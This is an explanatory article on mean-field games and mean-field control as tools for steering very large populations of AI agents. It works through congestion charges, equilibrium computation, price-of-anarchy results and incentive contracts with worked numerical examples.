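# Steering large populations of interacting AI agents with mean-field control methods

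## What a mean-field model is and what steering means

A mean-field model describes a very large population of interacting agents by the share of them in each state, instead of following each agent separately. An agent is anything that makes choices and reacts to the others, such as a driver picking a road, a trader, a household battery, or an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own). Researchers have used such models for about twenty years to study traffic, crowds, electricity grids and financial markets. Some now ask whether the same mathematics could help someone keep a population of AI agents in order without supervising each one.

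The question has become practical because of the number of agents that could soon be running. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the next wave of AI hardware could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits chip production. They estimated that the computing power produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones, though slow data-centre construction could delay this. Reading one minute of output a day from each of a hundred million agents would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. Other AI systems could do the reading, but they would still be looking at agents one by one, and some problems exist only in the aggregate, such as a traffic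 jam, which can't be found by inspecting a single driver's route.

### From many agents to one distribution

Tracking all the agents jointly is hard because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of N agents can take k different actions, the population has k^N possible combinations of actions, so faster computers do little to help. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) treats this growth as a main obstacle to learning good behaviour for large groups, and illustrates a way around it with a computer network under attack. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or healthy, so it has four possible states. A hundred such computers have 4^100 joint states, or about 10^60, which is far too many to list. But if only the number of computers in each state matters, the network can be described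 by four counts that add up to a hundred, and there are 176,851 ways to choose them. For a network of millions, it is easier still to replace the counts with four shares that add up to one.

These shares of agents in each state, or taking each action, at a given time make up the population distribution, which is the "mean field" of the name. The model also has a representative agent, a typical agent who responds to the population distribution but is too small to move it. In the network example, a computer's chance of catching the infection depends on its own state and the state of the network as a whole, not on any particular neighbour. To get tomorrow's share of computers in a given state, one multiplies today's share in each state by the chance that a computer in that state will be in the given state tomorrow, then adds up the results. This calculation is the same length for a thousand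 computers as for a billion.

The mean-field approach also greatly reduces the computation needed to simulate every agent. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, and a pairwise simulation has to evaluate all of them at every step. If the agents react only to a few averages, the simulation can compute those averages once per step and then update each agent, which takes on the order of a million operations.

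The agents also need less information. *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) observes that a player in a very large game could never collect detailed information about all the others and has no use for it anyway, because a strategy based on the population distribution is enough. The appeal for oversight is that an overseer might need only totals, if the distribution is enough to predict how the population will move.

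### Where the method came from

The idea comes from physics. In 1907 Pierre Weiss explained magnetism by supposing that each small magnet inside a piece of iron responds to the average field of all the others. This reduced a problem about a huge number of interacting magnets to a problem about one magnet in an average field. Mark Kac and Henry McKean later worked out when this simplification is mathematically justified for large systems of moving particles.

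Game theorists developed a similar idea. Robert Aumann and others studied games with a continuum of players, so numerous that no single one affects the outcome, but most of that work concerned static games, in which everyone chooses once. Two groups, working independently and at about the same time, extended the idea to populations that evolve over time. The French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the term "mean field games" around 2005. Their survey, *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007), describes a very large number of rational players who each see little of the game and choose based on the overall information that everyone's actions generate. Lasry and Lions took their examples from economics and finance.

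The other group were control engineers, motivated by problems such as power control in wireless networks and road traffic. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, started from the observation that any other single agent has a negligible influence on a given agent, while the population as a whole affects it strongly. They called their method the Nash certainty equivalence principle, though the French name has mostly replaced it. Their version already allowed for several classes of agent, each with its own dynamics, so the method has never strictly required a uniform population.

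Both groups added choice to the physics. Unlike a particle, a driver plans ahead. She picks a road partly because of where she expects the other drivers to be, and they do the same.

### Who decides: games and control

Once agents choose, a model has to specify on whose behalf they do it, and here the field splits into two kinds of model.

A mean-field game is a model in which each agent optimises for itself against the population distribution, and those choices together reproduce that distribution. Huang and colleagues describe the solution as a closed loop. One assumes a course for the population distribution over time, finds the best behaviour for a single agent who takes that course as given, and calculates the distribution that would result if every agent behaved that way. If the result matches the assumed course, the game is solved. If not, one has to try another course. Mathematicians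 call a course that reproduces itself a fixed point. It is the large-population version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Real populations are finite, so the match is only approximate, but it improves as the population grows. For games in which everybody chooses once, Cardaliaguet proves that with enough players, the most anyone could gain by deviating becomes as small as one likes.

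Mean-field control is a model in which one planner picks a common rule for all agents. The solution is the rule with the lowest average cost (or the highest average reward), so there is no equilibrium to check. Each agent can apply the rule to its own state, so the planner does not need to send orders at every moment. In Carmona and Laurière's network, the planner chooses four probabilities, one for each state a computer can be in. Each computer then uses the probability for its current state to decide at random whether to request a change in its protection. The planner's objective adds up the cost of protection and the penalty for infection across the network.

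The equations for the two problems look so alike that people confuse them. Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012), in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, trace the difference to the order of two steps. In the game, an agent first optimises with the distribution frozen, because one agent's choice has practically no effect on it. The modeller then requires the frozen distribution to match the one the agents produce. In control, all agents share a rule from the start, so changing the rule also changes the distribution, and the planner must account for that while optimising. *Mean Field Games and Applications* (2020), a survey of numerical methods, makes the same distinction.

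If each computer's owner decides whether to protect it, she compares the price of protection with her own risk at the present level of infection. She has no reason to count the infections her machine would pass on to others. A planner does count them, and so would probably protect more machines. An overseer of self-interested agents mostly wants to close this gap between what the owners choose and what a planner would choose.

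### Why large averages become predictable

All of this relies on averages being more predictable than individuals. Suppose 4,000 computers are undefended and healthy, and each has a one-in-ten chance of catching the infection by tomorrow. If the chances are independent, about 400 will catch it, typically give or take 20. With only 40 such computers, the expected number is 4, give or take 2, so the forecast can easily be off by half and isn't much use.

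Because the computers infect each other, their fates are not independent, and the ordinary law of large numbers does not directly apply. A result called propagation of chaos fills this gap. Physicists use "chaos" here to mean statistical independence, which "propagates" if it persists over time. When agents start out independent and each is linked to the rest only through averages, any handful of them in a very large population remain nearly independent later on. Kac first proved this for a simplified model of a gas. Collisions make the particles' velocities depend on one another, but *Uniform propagation of chaos for the thermostated Kac model* (2020) explains that these correlations are expected to weaken as the number of particles grows. Intuitively, two agents picked from a huge population have hardly influenced each other, directly or through anyone else. The averages therefore fluctuate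 little, and the population distribution follows a predictable path even though no individual agent does.

A common shock is a random event that hits all agents at once, so its effect doesn't average out in a large population. For example, the release of a new attack might double every computer's risk. About 800 of the 4,000 machines would then catch the infection, and adding more machines to the network would not bring the proportion back down. Such shocks have a large place in Carmona and Laurière's theory. With them, the agents are nearly independent only given the shock, and the population distribution becomes random. An overseer can still predict the distribution, but only conditional on the shock.

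### The steering problem

In mean-field control, the agents follow the planner's rule. A company that runs its own fleet of AI agents may be close to being such a planner, since it can train or instruct them all. A regulator has less control, as does a marketplace where agents from a thousand different firms trade with each other. Steering here means influencing a population whose members still choose for themselves. The overseer, who may be a platform, developer, regulator or operator, changes something in the agents' situation. The agents respond to the change and to each other, which produces a new population distribution. The mean-field game is used to predict this response, while mean-field control gives a benchmark, the best average result possible if every agent obeyed.

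Posing a steering problem first requires stating the overseer's goal, which concerns the population distribution rather than any particular agent. For example, an operator may want to keep the share of agents calling the same overloaded service below some limit, or a regulator may want few of the agents in a market to be fixing prices.

Steering problems also differ in what the overseer observes. At one extreme, it sees every agent's state. More realistically, it sees totals such as traffic volumes, prices or error counts, which may arrive late and may come with a small sample of individual records.

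The overseer also needs levers, the things it can change, and four kinds are common. It can use payments, charging or rewarding agents for what they do, as a road toll does. It can control information, deciding what agents learn about the state of the whole, for instance by publishing a congestion forecast. It can change the rules of the environment, altering which actions agents can take or what follows from them, for instance by capping requests per minute. It can also plant agents whose behaviour it controls in the population and rely on the rest to react to them.

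Finally, the overseer may not know the agents' goals, how they learn from experience, or which agents are in contact with each other. Much of the difficulty of steering comes from this missing knowledge. For example, an overseer that knows exactly how drivers value their time can calculate what toll to set, but one that doesn't has to find the toll by trial and error on the same drivers it is trying to steer.

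### What the method assumes

Carmona and Laurière list three requirements for replacing a finite population by its mean field: symmetry among the agents, weak coupling, and a population large enough for propagation of chaos to hold. For steering, it helps to split these requirements further and add one about how the population responds to levers.

1. There are many agents, enough for random differences between them to cancel.
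2. The agents are exchangeable, which means that one can swap them without changing the statistics of the population. They may be in different states at any moment, but their identities carry no extra information.
3. Each agent is individually negligible, so that no single one can move the population distribution.
4. The agents affect each other only through an aggregate, such as a price, a level of congestion or the share of infected machines.
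5. The randomness in each agent's behaviour is independent of the randomness in the others', apart from any common shocks that the model explicitly includes.
6. The population responds predictably to the levers. Models used for steering typically assume a smooth response, in which a slightly stronger incentive produces a slightly different population. According to *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), whether populations of language-model agents ever respond like this is an empirical question.

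A population can meet one of these conditions while badly failing another. A million agents that all act on the same coin toss are exchangeable, since swapping any two of them changes nothing, but they are not independent, and their average is no easier to predict than a single toss. Theorists have loosened some of the conditions. Some models replace the single uniform population with several classes of agent, provided each class is large. Others combine a crowd of small agents with one major player, an agent big enough to move the population distribution alone. To use these extensions, the overseer must know more, either which classes exist and in what proportions, or which agent is the major player and what its objective is.

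## Selfish equilibrium, planned optimum and the charge that joins them

Suppose a large population of agents can send requests to either of two services. The fast service has a delay of x, where x is the share of agents using it, and the slow service always has a delay of 1. Game theorists call this set-up Pigou's network, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 proposed taxing people for the congestion they cause. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) solves it both as a mean-field game and as a mean-field control problem, and the two solutions differ.

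In the game, agents on the slow service move over as long as x is below 1, because the fast service still has the shorter delay. They stop only at x = 1, when everybody is on the fast service and waits 1. A planner would instead minimise the average delay,

C(x) = x · x + (1 − x) · 1.

The average delay is lowest at x = 1/2, where its derivative, 2x − 1, is zero and its value is 3/4. Half the agents then wait half as long as in the selfish equilibrium, and the other half wait as long as they did there. The selfish equilibrium makes the average delay 4/3 times as long without shortening any agent's wait.

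The planner's solution is fragile, though. Suppose the planner has each agent choose a service by flipping a fair coin, which gives an expected delay of 3/4. An agent that ignores the coin and always uses the fast service waits only 1/2. In *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) define the "price of instability" as the most one agent can gain by abandoning the planner's rule, which here is 1/4. If a fifth of the population defects, the share on the fast service rises to 0.6. The defectors wait 0.6, while the agents still flipping coins wait 0.8 on average, so they would also do better by defecting.

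An overseer that can't give orders therefore needs a way to make x = 1/2 the selfish choice. A charge can do this, here and in much more general games. But in most of those games the agents act repeatedly, so even finding the equilibrium takes some work.

### Solving a game that unfolds over time

When agents act over several periods, checking a guessed path of the population distribution takes two calculations. The backward step takes the path as given and finds the representative agent's best action in each state, working back from the last period. The forward step starts from the known initial distribution and computes the path that results when every agent follows those actions. If this path differs from the guess, one revises the guess and repeats both steps.

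For example, suppose the agents use the two services for two days, all start on the slow service, and switching costs 0.4. A first guess might be that 60% of agents are on the fast service on both days, since at that share an agent with one day left is indifferent between switching, which costs 0.4 plus a delay of 0.6, and staying, which costs 1. Working backward, an agent on the fast service on day two expects a delay of 0.6, and an agent on the slow service expects a cost of 1 whether or not it switches. On day one, staying therefore costs 1 + 1 = 2, and switching costs 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6. The guess is wrong because every agent switches, so the forward step gives a share of 1 instead of 0.6.

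If the guess is 80%, switching on day one costs 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2, the same as staying. Agents are then indifferent, so exactly 80% of them can switch, which matches the guess. If agents looked only one day ahead, switching would stop at 60%.

For a general game with finitely many states and actions, write mₜ(s) for the share of agents in state s at time t, and c(s, a, mₜ) for the cost of taking action a there. The chance of moving from s to s′ is p(s′ | s, a, mₜ), and Vₜ(s) is the lowest expected cost from time t onward for an agent in state s. The backward step is

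Vₜ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a, mₜ) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a, mₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

which starts from the cost at the final time. The actions that achieve the minimum give the agent's rule πₜ(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. (If several actions tie, as at 80%, the rule can mix them.) The forward step is

mₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ mₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, mₜ),

which starts from the known distribution m₀. The distribution appears in the first equation and the rule in the second, so one can't finish either without the other. If costs and transition probabilities change continuously with the distribution, at least one equilibrium exists, as Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, prove for a general class of such games. They also prove that a snapshot of the population isn't always enough to value an action. Two populations can look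 the same today and still call for different valuations, because they will look different later.

Much of the theory uses continuous time and space, where the two steps become differential equations. Let an agent at position s choose a velocity α while random jitter pushes it around, and let it pay ½|α|² for effort plus a cost f(s, m) that depends on the crowd. In this case the system that Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, study takes the form

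−∂u/∂t − Δu + ½|∇u|² = f(s, m), with u(T, s) = g(s, m(T)),

∂m/∂t − Δm − div(m ∇u) = 0, with m(0, s) = m₀(s).

The first line is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Its unknown u(t, s) is the lowest expected remaining cost for an agent at s at time t, the continuous counterpart of Vₜ(s), and g is the cost at the final time T. The gradient ∇u points in the direction in which the remaining cost rises fastest, so the best velocity is −∇u. The term ½|∇u|² is the agent's saving from moving that way, net of effort, and the Laplacian Δu accounts for the jitter. The second line is the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how the population density m changes. Its divergence term gives the flow of agents in and out of each place as they move at velocity −∇u, and Δm spreads the population out because of the jitter. One solves the first equation backward from T and the second forward from 0.

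### Why naive iteration fails

The procedure above doesn't specify how to revise a failed guess. Using the path from the forward step as the next guess can cycle forever, as Cui (2024) shows with a small example in *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games*. Translated to services, the example has two identical services, A and B, each with a delay equal to its share of users. The only equilibrium is an even split. If the first guess is that 60% use A, every agent prefers B, so the next guess is that nobody uses A. Every agent then prefers A, and the guessed share for A keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

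Fictitious play fixes this by having agents respond to the average of all past rounds instead of the latest one. Starting from 0.6 again, the first response is 0, which lowers the average to 0.3. The next response is 1, which raises it to about 0.53, and the following averages are 0.4, 0.52 and 0.43. The responses still jump between 0 and 1, but the nth round can move the average by at most 1/n, so the average approaches one half.

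The same swinging can occur in other problems. Mathematicians usually prove that an iteration converges by showing that it is a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two starting guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor. Cui proves that when agents choose their best responses from a finite list of rules, as they do when they always pick the single best action, the iteration is not a contraction unless it gives the same result for every guess. This is because a tiny change in the guess can flip every agent's best action at once. Naive iteration may still converge in these cases, but the usual proof doesn't apply.

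Cui's remedy is to have agents choose better actions more often but not always, with a "temperature" that sets how random they are. At a high enough temperature the iteration is guaranteed to converge, though possibly to something far from the original game's equilibrium. In the example with two identical services, the guarantee holds for temperatures above 1, and in practice the iteration converged at temperatures from about 0.7 upward. Cui measured solutions by their exploitability, the most a single agent could gain by deviating. Fictitious play by itself found the exact equilibrium only in the two-service problem, not in a version of rock-paper-scissors or an epidemic model. In the epidemic model, the best result at a fixed temperature with a uniformly random starting rule had an average exploitability of about 0.28. Repeatedly restarting from the latest rule and raising the temperature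 reduced this to about 0.07.

These methods compute an equilibrium, but real agents could produce the same swings if they all reacted at once to the same published load.

### One equilibrium or several

Whether damped iteration has a single place to settle depends on how agents feel about crowds. Lasry and Lions gave the standard condition for uniqueness. For any two distributions m and m′, it requires

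∫ ( f(s, m′) − f(s, m) ) d(m′ − m)(s) ≥ 0.

The condition means that when the population shifts from m to m′, the states that gain agents must on balance become more costly relative to the states that lose them. Agents with such costs are averse to crowds. For the two identical services, moving a share d of the population from A to B makes B more costly by d and A less costly by d, so the integral is 2d², which is positive whenever d isn't zero. Garrido-Merchán notes that suitably damped iterations also converge under this condition. Uniqueness requires either that the inequality be strict or that the agents' own optimisation provide the strictness.

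Now suppose the agents imitate each other, and each service has a cost of 1 minus its share of users. This might describe agents choosing a communication format that is useful only if others use it too. The integral becomes −2d², and the condition fails. There are now three equilibria: everybody on A, everybody on B, and an even split. The even split is unstable, because a slight excess on either service makes that service more attractive and draws in the rest. Cui illustrates multiple equilibria with a herd of animals that could settle on any of several hunting grounds.

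If there are several equilibria, the agents' cost functions alone don't predict what they will do, because the outcome also depends on where they started. A temporary push may then move the population to a different equilibrium permanently, which an overseer can do deliberately or by accident. Experiments can test whether populations of language models have several stable states.

The standard uniqueness proof also assumes that the crowd affects agents' costs but not how they move between states. In the network of infected computers, the share of infected machines changes each machine's chance of infection, so crowd-averse costs alone would not guarantee a single equilibrium.

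### How many agents are enough

All this describes an infinite population. In a finite one the equilibrium is only approximate. If N agents all follow the mean-field equilibrium rule, the most that any of them can gain by deviating is at most a constant times 1/√N, which is also the rate at which random fluctuations in the shares shrink as N grows. Garrido-Merchán tabulates 1/√N, without the constant, as 0.316 for ten agents, 0.1 for a hundred, 0.032 for a thousand and 0.01 for ten thousand. Benchmarks in multi-agent learning typically have between two and twenty-five agents, where the bound can be as large as the whole range of payoffs and so guarantees nothing. Success or failure on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a million agents.

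Besides independent randomness, the rate requires the costs and transition probabilities to be Lipschitz continuous in the distribution, so that a change in the distribution changes them by at most a proportional amount. Cui gives an example where continuity fails. Suppose agents vote at random between two options and the majority wins. Even with many agents, the vote splits almost evenly and either option is equally likely to win, so no deterministic mean-field model can predict the winner.

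Hard cutoffs can cause the same trouble for an overseer. If a service shuts down whenever more than half the population is on it, and the typical load is almost exactly half, small random fluctuations determine whether it runs. Slowing the service gradually would make the outcome much easier to predict, but if the slowdown were steep enough, the prediction would be useful only for very large populations.

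### One planner, whose state is the whole distribution

In mean-field control there is no guess to reproduce, so one can treat the whole population as a single decision-maker. Its state is the distribution mₜ, its action is the rule πₜ that all agents follow, and the forward equation above gives its next state. Write W for the lowest average cost that the planner can still achieve. Then

Wₜ(mₜ) = min over rules πₜ of [ average cost now + Wₜ₊₁(mₜ₊₁) ].

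This has the same form as the single agent's backward equation, with a distribution in place of the agent's state. The planner therefore solves an ordinary optimisation problem, but over a much larger state space. If each agent chooses between two services, the planner's state is the fraction of agents using one of them, which can be any number between 0 and 1. With a hundred agent states, the distribution takes 99 numbers to describe.

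In the two-day example, the planner minimises the switching costs plus two days of average delay, 0.4x + 2(x² + 1 − x), assuming that agents who switch do so on the first day and stay there. The minimum is at x = 0.4, half the equilibrium share of 0.8. The average cost falls from 2 at equilibrium to 1.68.

Cui reports recent results showing that, in a large population of interchangeable agents, a planner who must give every agent the same rule does almost as well as one who can give them different rules. A common rule can still send different agents to different places, as in the computer network.

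### The missing cost

The selfish equilibrium differs from the planned optimum because each agent ignores the delay it adds for others. If 600 of 1,000 agents are using the fast service, each waits 0.6. One more agent joining them would also wait about 0.6, and would add 0.001 to the delay of each of the other 600, or another 0.6 in total. Its choice would add about 1.2 to the population's total delay, while choosing the slow service would add only 1. The agent still joins the fast service because it compares only its own wait of 0.6 with the slow service's 1.

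Economists call the delay that an agent imposes on others an externality. In general, if a service has delay d(x), the total delay of its users is x · d(x), and the derivative of this is

d(x) + x · d′(x).

The first term is the delay a new user experiences, and the second is the externality, the extra delay the user causes for everyone already there. A charge of x · d′(x) makes the user take both into account. On the fast service, d(x) = x, so the charge is also x, which is 1/2 at the optimum.

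If the overseer fixes the charge at 1/2, in the same units as delay, the delay plus charge is x + 1/2 for the fast service and still 1 for the slow one. These are equal at x = 1/2, which is the planner's solution, and agents choose it without any instruction.

With the charge, users of the fast service wait 1/2 and pay 1/2, for a total cost of 1. Users of the slow service also bear a cost of 1, so every agent bears the same cost as before the charge. The entire improvement is in the revenue, which is 1/2 from half the population, or 1/4 per agent. If the overseer returns it in equal shares, each agent's cost falls to 3/4. If the overseer keeps it, the agents gain nothing, and they (or their owners) have good reason to resist the charge or look for a way around it.

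### The charge in a dynamic game

In a dynamic game an agent's cost f(y, m) depends on its own state y and on the whole distribution m, so the ordinary derivative d′(x) isn't enough. Its replacement is the derivative of the cost with respect to the distribution, written δf/δm(y, m)(s). It measures how quickly the cost of an agent in state y rises as one adds a little extra population in state s. Averaging this over all the agents who might be affected gives the charge for being in state s:

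τ(s, m) = ∫ δf/δm(y, m)(s) m(dy).

Extra population on the fast service raises each user's cost at a rate of 1. Those users are a share x of the population, so the charge is x. Extra population on the slow service delays nobody, so its charge is zero, as before.

Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues prove that, with this charge, the game between selfish agents has the same solution as the planner's control problem, including the same path of the population distribution. In their model the agents choose a velocity at a quadratic cost, as in the equations above, and the overseer adds a similar charge to the cost at the final time. The proof requires the planner's equations to have a unique solution, which they do if the costs satisfy a suitable convexity condition. It also requires the costs, with the charge included, to be regular enough that solving an agent's optimality equations gives its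 best behaviour.

In the two-day example, the charge on each day would equal that day's share on the fast service. At the planned share of 0.4, an agent that switches incurs 0.4 for the switch, 0.8 in delay and 0.8 in charges, for a total of 2. Staying on the slow service also costs 2, so the charge makes the planner's solution an equilibrium. The right daily charge is lower than in the one-day case because the switching cost already deters some agents.

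The derivative with respect to the distribution is defined only up to a constant, since raising the charge equally in every state changes nobody's choice. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues choose the constant so that the derivative averages to zero over the population. In the one-day example, this replaces the charge of 1/2 with a charge of 1/4 on the fast service and a payment of 1/4 to users of the slow one. The budget balances without a separate refund, and everyone bears 3/4.

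The overseer can introduce the charge gradually. The same authors multiply it by a factor λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives the original game and λ = 1 gives the planner's solution. In the example, the share of agents using the fast service at equilibrium is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/2, this share is two thirds and the average delay is 7/9, so half of the charge achieves eight ninths of the possible improvement. They prove that for crowd-averse agents the average cost, excluding the charge, never rises as λ increases. Under stronger conditions, the equilibrium also changes continuously with λ. Starting with a low charge, observing the effect and then raising it is therefore reasonable, but only in populations that meet these conditions.

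### What the overseer needs to know

To set the charge, the overseer needs to know only the total load on the fast service and how its delay rises with load. It also needs a meter at the point of use to charge each user. It doesn't need a record of who the users are, where they came from or what they did before. Road tolls can likewise work without the operator knowing where drivers are going.

To set a fixed charge of 1/2, the overseer has to know in advance that half the population should be on the fast service. If the slow service had a delay of 0.8 instead, the optimal share and the right charge would both be 0.4. A charge that always equals the current load x would move the population to the new optimum without anyone telling the overseer that the slow service had changed. But the example assumes that delay and money share a unit. If some agents care more about delay than others, the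 overseer has to know the harm in money terms, which depends on who is waiting.

Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, study an overseer in almost this position, one that knows how much harm the use of a shared resource causes at each level of load but not how much individual users would lose by giving it up. They confirm that if each additional user does more harm than the last, charging for marginal harm produces a single equilibrium, which is optimal. The fast service satisfies this condition.

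The charge can fail badly when harm levels off as use grows. If a service is already so overloaded that one more request hardly makes it worse, the marginal harm is small, so the charge is small too, and agents have little reason to leave. The service can then stay overloaded even though there is another equilibrium with fewer users, a higher charge and a much lower total cost. Babaioff and colleagues show that there is no limit on how much worse the bad equilibrium can be, and that agents who keep responding to current conditions can end up in it.

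A constant charge can give a better worst-case guarantee than the marginal-harm charge. Let H be the ratio of the largest marginal harm to the smallest. A constant charge set at the geometric mean of the two keeps every equilibrium within a factor of √H of the optimum, and no charge that depends only on load can guarantee better. With the marginal-harm charge, the worst case grows in proportion to H. If H is 100, the constant charge guarantees a factor of 10. An overseer that is confident about which equilibrium the population will reach should charge the marginal harm, while one that isn't may prefer the cruder constant charge.

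Even when the charge leaves only one equilibrium, the agents may not reach it. Without a charge, the two-service example settles in one round, because everybody prefers the fast service at any load below 1. With a fixed charge of 1/2, agents prefer the fast service if its last reported share was below one half and the slow one if it was above. If they all react at once, they swing between the services, as in the naive iteration. The average delay is 1 in every round, whether everybody is on the fast service or the slow one, so the charge collects money every other round without reducing delay. For the charge to work, the agents have to adjust gradually, at different times, or in response to an average of past loads.

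### How much selfishness costs in general

*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) defines the "price of anarchy" as the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the planner's average cost. This ratio is 4/3 in the one-day example and 2/1.68, or about 1.19, in the two-day version. The paper studies linear-quadratic games, in which the agents' states change linearly and their costs are quadratic. These games have explicit solutions, so the ratio can be calculated directly, and the paper gives an exact condition for it to equal 1. *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria* (2012) uses a different model, in which agents choose only once but care about both crowding and how close they are to others. It reports a ratio of about 1.8 for one numerical case and gives an explicit tax that restores efficiency.

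Cardaliaguet and Rainer ask when a mean-field game has no gap between its equilibrium and the planner's optimum. The planner's equations add a term to those of the game, the same externality that the charge makes agents pay for. In the class of games they consider, equilibria are efficient from every starting distribution only if this term is zero everywhere. Because the derivative is normalised to average zero, an agent's effect on the others must then be the same in every state. Few games of practical interest have this property, so equilibria are usually inefficient for at least some starting distributions.

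One of their examples is a cost that depends on the distribution of agents but is the same for every agent, like air pollution that everybody breathes equally. No agent can lower its own exposure by moving, so the cost doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, even though the agents together determine its size. The game is efficient from every starting point only if the cost never changes.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer also bound the size of the gap. They measure the externality along the equilibrium path and show that a large externality forces a large gap. They also show that a small externality guarantees a small gap when the crowd's effect enters separately from the agent's choice of velocity and the total costs are convex. The constants in these bounds depend on the details of the game, so the bounds don't give a universal figure like 4/3. An overseer can still use them to judge where steering is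 worthwhile, since a charge gains little where the externality is close to constant.

A selfish population can also minimise a function, though not the average cost. In the one-day example, the equilibrium minimises x²/2 + (1 − x), while the planner minimises x² + (1 − x). The agents act as if crowding on the fast service mattered half as much as it does, and the load-dependent charge adds the other half. *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games* (2016) proves more generally that if the cost of crowding increases with the aggregate, every equilibrium also solves a convex optimisation problem. Standard optimisation software can then find the equilibrium without the guessing procedure.

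### Learning equilibria and rules from experience

When the costs and transition probabilities are unknown, a learning algorithm can replace the exact calculations used so far. To find an equilibrium, the algorithm trains a single agent against a fixed path of the distribution, simulates the whole population under the trained rule, and repeats. Garrido-Merchán points out that the training step doesn't need more computation as the population grows, because there is still only one rule to train. Convergence remains a problem. Cui replaced the exact backward step with a deep neural network, and in a simulated taxi problem the learned rule kept oscillating between two patterns of behaviour. Making the agents more random didn't help, because a random taxi driver performs so badly that no level of randomness (temperature) gave both convergence and a good result.

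Carmona and Laurière describe methods for a planner that learn directly on the space of distributions. One method lays a grid over the possible distributions and learns the value of each rule at each grid point. This is manageable for their four-state computer network, but the grid grows very quickly with the number of agent states. For linear-quadratic problems, they instead adjust a rule's parameters step by step, using a simulator to estimate which changes lower the average cost.

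Another way to handle many states is to learn which features of the distribution matter. Makkar and colleagues test this in a routing game with five origins and five destinations, where each route passes through one of four points in each of two intermediate layers. There are 400 combinations of trip and route but only 56 road segments, and delays depend only on how many agents are on each segment. Their algorithm isn't given this information and must learn a compact summary of the population from recorded data. With the same network size and training budget, it predicted rewards better than methods that didn't fully use this structure, and agents had less to gain by deviating from the rules it found. With plenty of data, it came close to methods that had access to the true distribution.

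Recorded data shows how costs and movements respond to distributions that past behaviour produced, but a new rule or charge may produce distributions that nobody has seen. Makkar and colleagues can guarantee a good result only if the records cover the situations that the new rule would create and some of the deviations that agents might try. If the fast service has never run with fewer than 80% of agents on it, the records may give very little information about its delay when half of them use it.

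## Steering with payments when the agents' goals and learning are unknown

In the two-service example, the overseer could work out the right charge on paper. In most games it has to search over payment rules and judge each one by the equilibrium it leads to. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others react. The overseer announces a rule, the population settles into an equilibrium under it, and the overseer picks the rule whose equilibrium it prefers. If θ stands for the settings of the rule, m for the path of the population distribution and G for the overseer's objective, the problem is to

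maximise G(θ, m) over θ, where m is an equilibrium of the game with rule θ.

For example, a charge of θ on the fast service gives an equilibrium share of 1 − θ and an average delay of (1 − θ)² + θ, which is lowest at θ = 1/2.

Usually there is no such formula, so testing a rule means solving a game. If the game has several equilibria, the overseer also can't be sure which one it will get. *Transition-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies games that meet the uniqueness conditions described earlier, so each rule has exactly one equilibrium. In one example, a ride-hailing platform adds a service charge in districts with too many drivers, so that drivers spread out and answer more requests. Li and colleagues train the overseer's policy and the agents' behaviour together in simulation, with up to 100,000 agents. They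 found that the result could depend heavily on the overseer's starting policy.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

An overseer often sees what an agent achieves but not how hard it tried. Contract theory studies this problem, usually with one "principal" who hires one agent or a few. Elie, Mastrolia and Possamaï (2016), in *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents*, extended the theory to a continuum of agents who affect each other. The principal first works out how much effort the agents will make in equilibrium under any contract, then looks for the contract with the best result.

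In the main example, each agent runs a project that benefits from its own effort and from everyone else's. In a simplified version, a unit of effort raises the agent's own project by 1 and adds β in total to the projects of others. Effort a costs the agent ½ca², and the principal pays a fixed sum plus a share z of the gain in the agent's project. The agent increases its effort until the marginal cost, ca, equals z. Since a unit of effort is worth 1 + β to the principal, the best share is z = 1 + β. If β is 0.2, each agent receives 120% of its own project's gain, and the principal offsets the extra 20% by lowering the fixed sum. This extra share is the reverse of the externality charge: it rewards agents for benefiting others, so they don't rely on others' work instead of making an effort themselves.

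This contract puts all the risk on the agents, which works only because the example assumes that neither side minds risk. Elie and colleagues also solve a version in which the principal dislikes variation in pay. If λ measures this dislike and σ² is the variance that luck adds to a project, the best share falls to (1 + β)/(1 + 2λcσ²), so the incentive should be weaker when results depend more on luck.

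*Continuous-Time Principal-Agent Problem in Degenerate Systems* (2019) allows only contracts with at least one equilibrium, because otherwise the principal couldn't predict how the agents would react. When a contract has several equilibria, Elie and colleagues let the principal choose among them, but real agents may not reach the one their overseer would choose.

Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents*, study agents that move between a finite number of states and whose hidden effort changes their chances of moving. A related paper, *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games* (2018), suggests epidemics and cyber security as applications. In a computer network, for instance, an overseer might pay owners according to whether their machines are infected, without seeing what they did to protect them.

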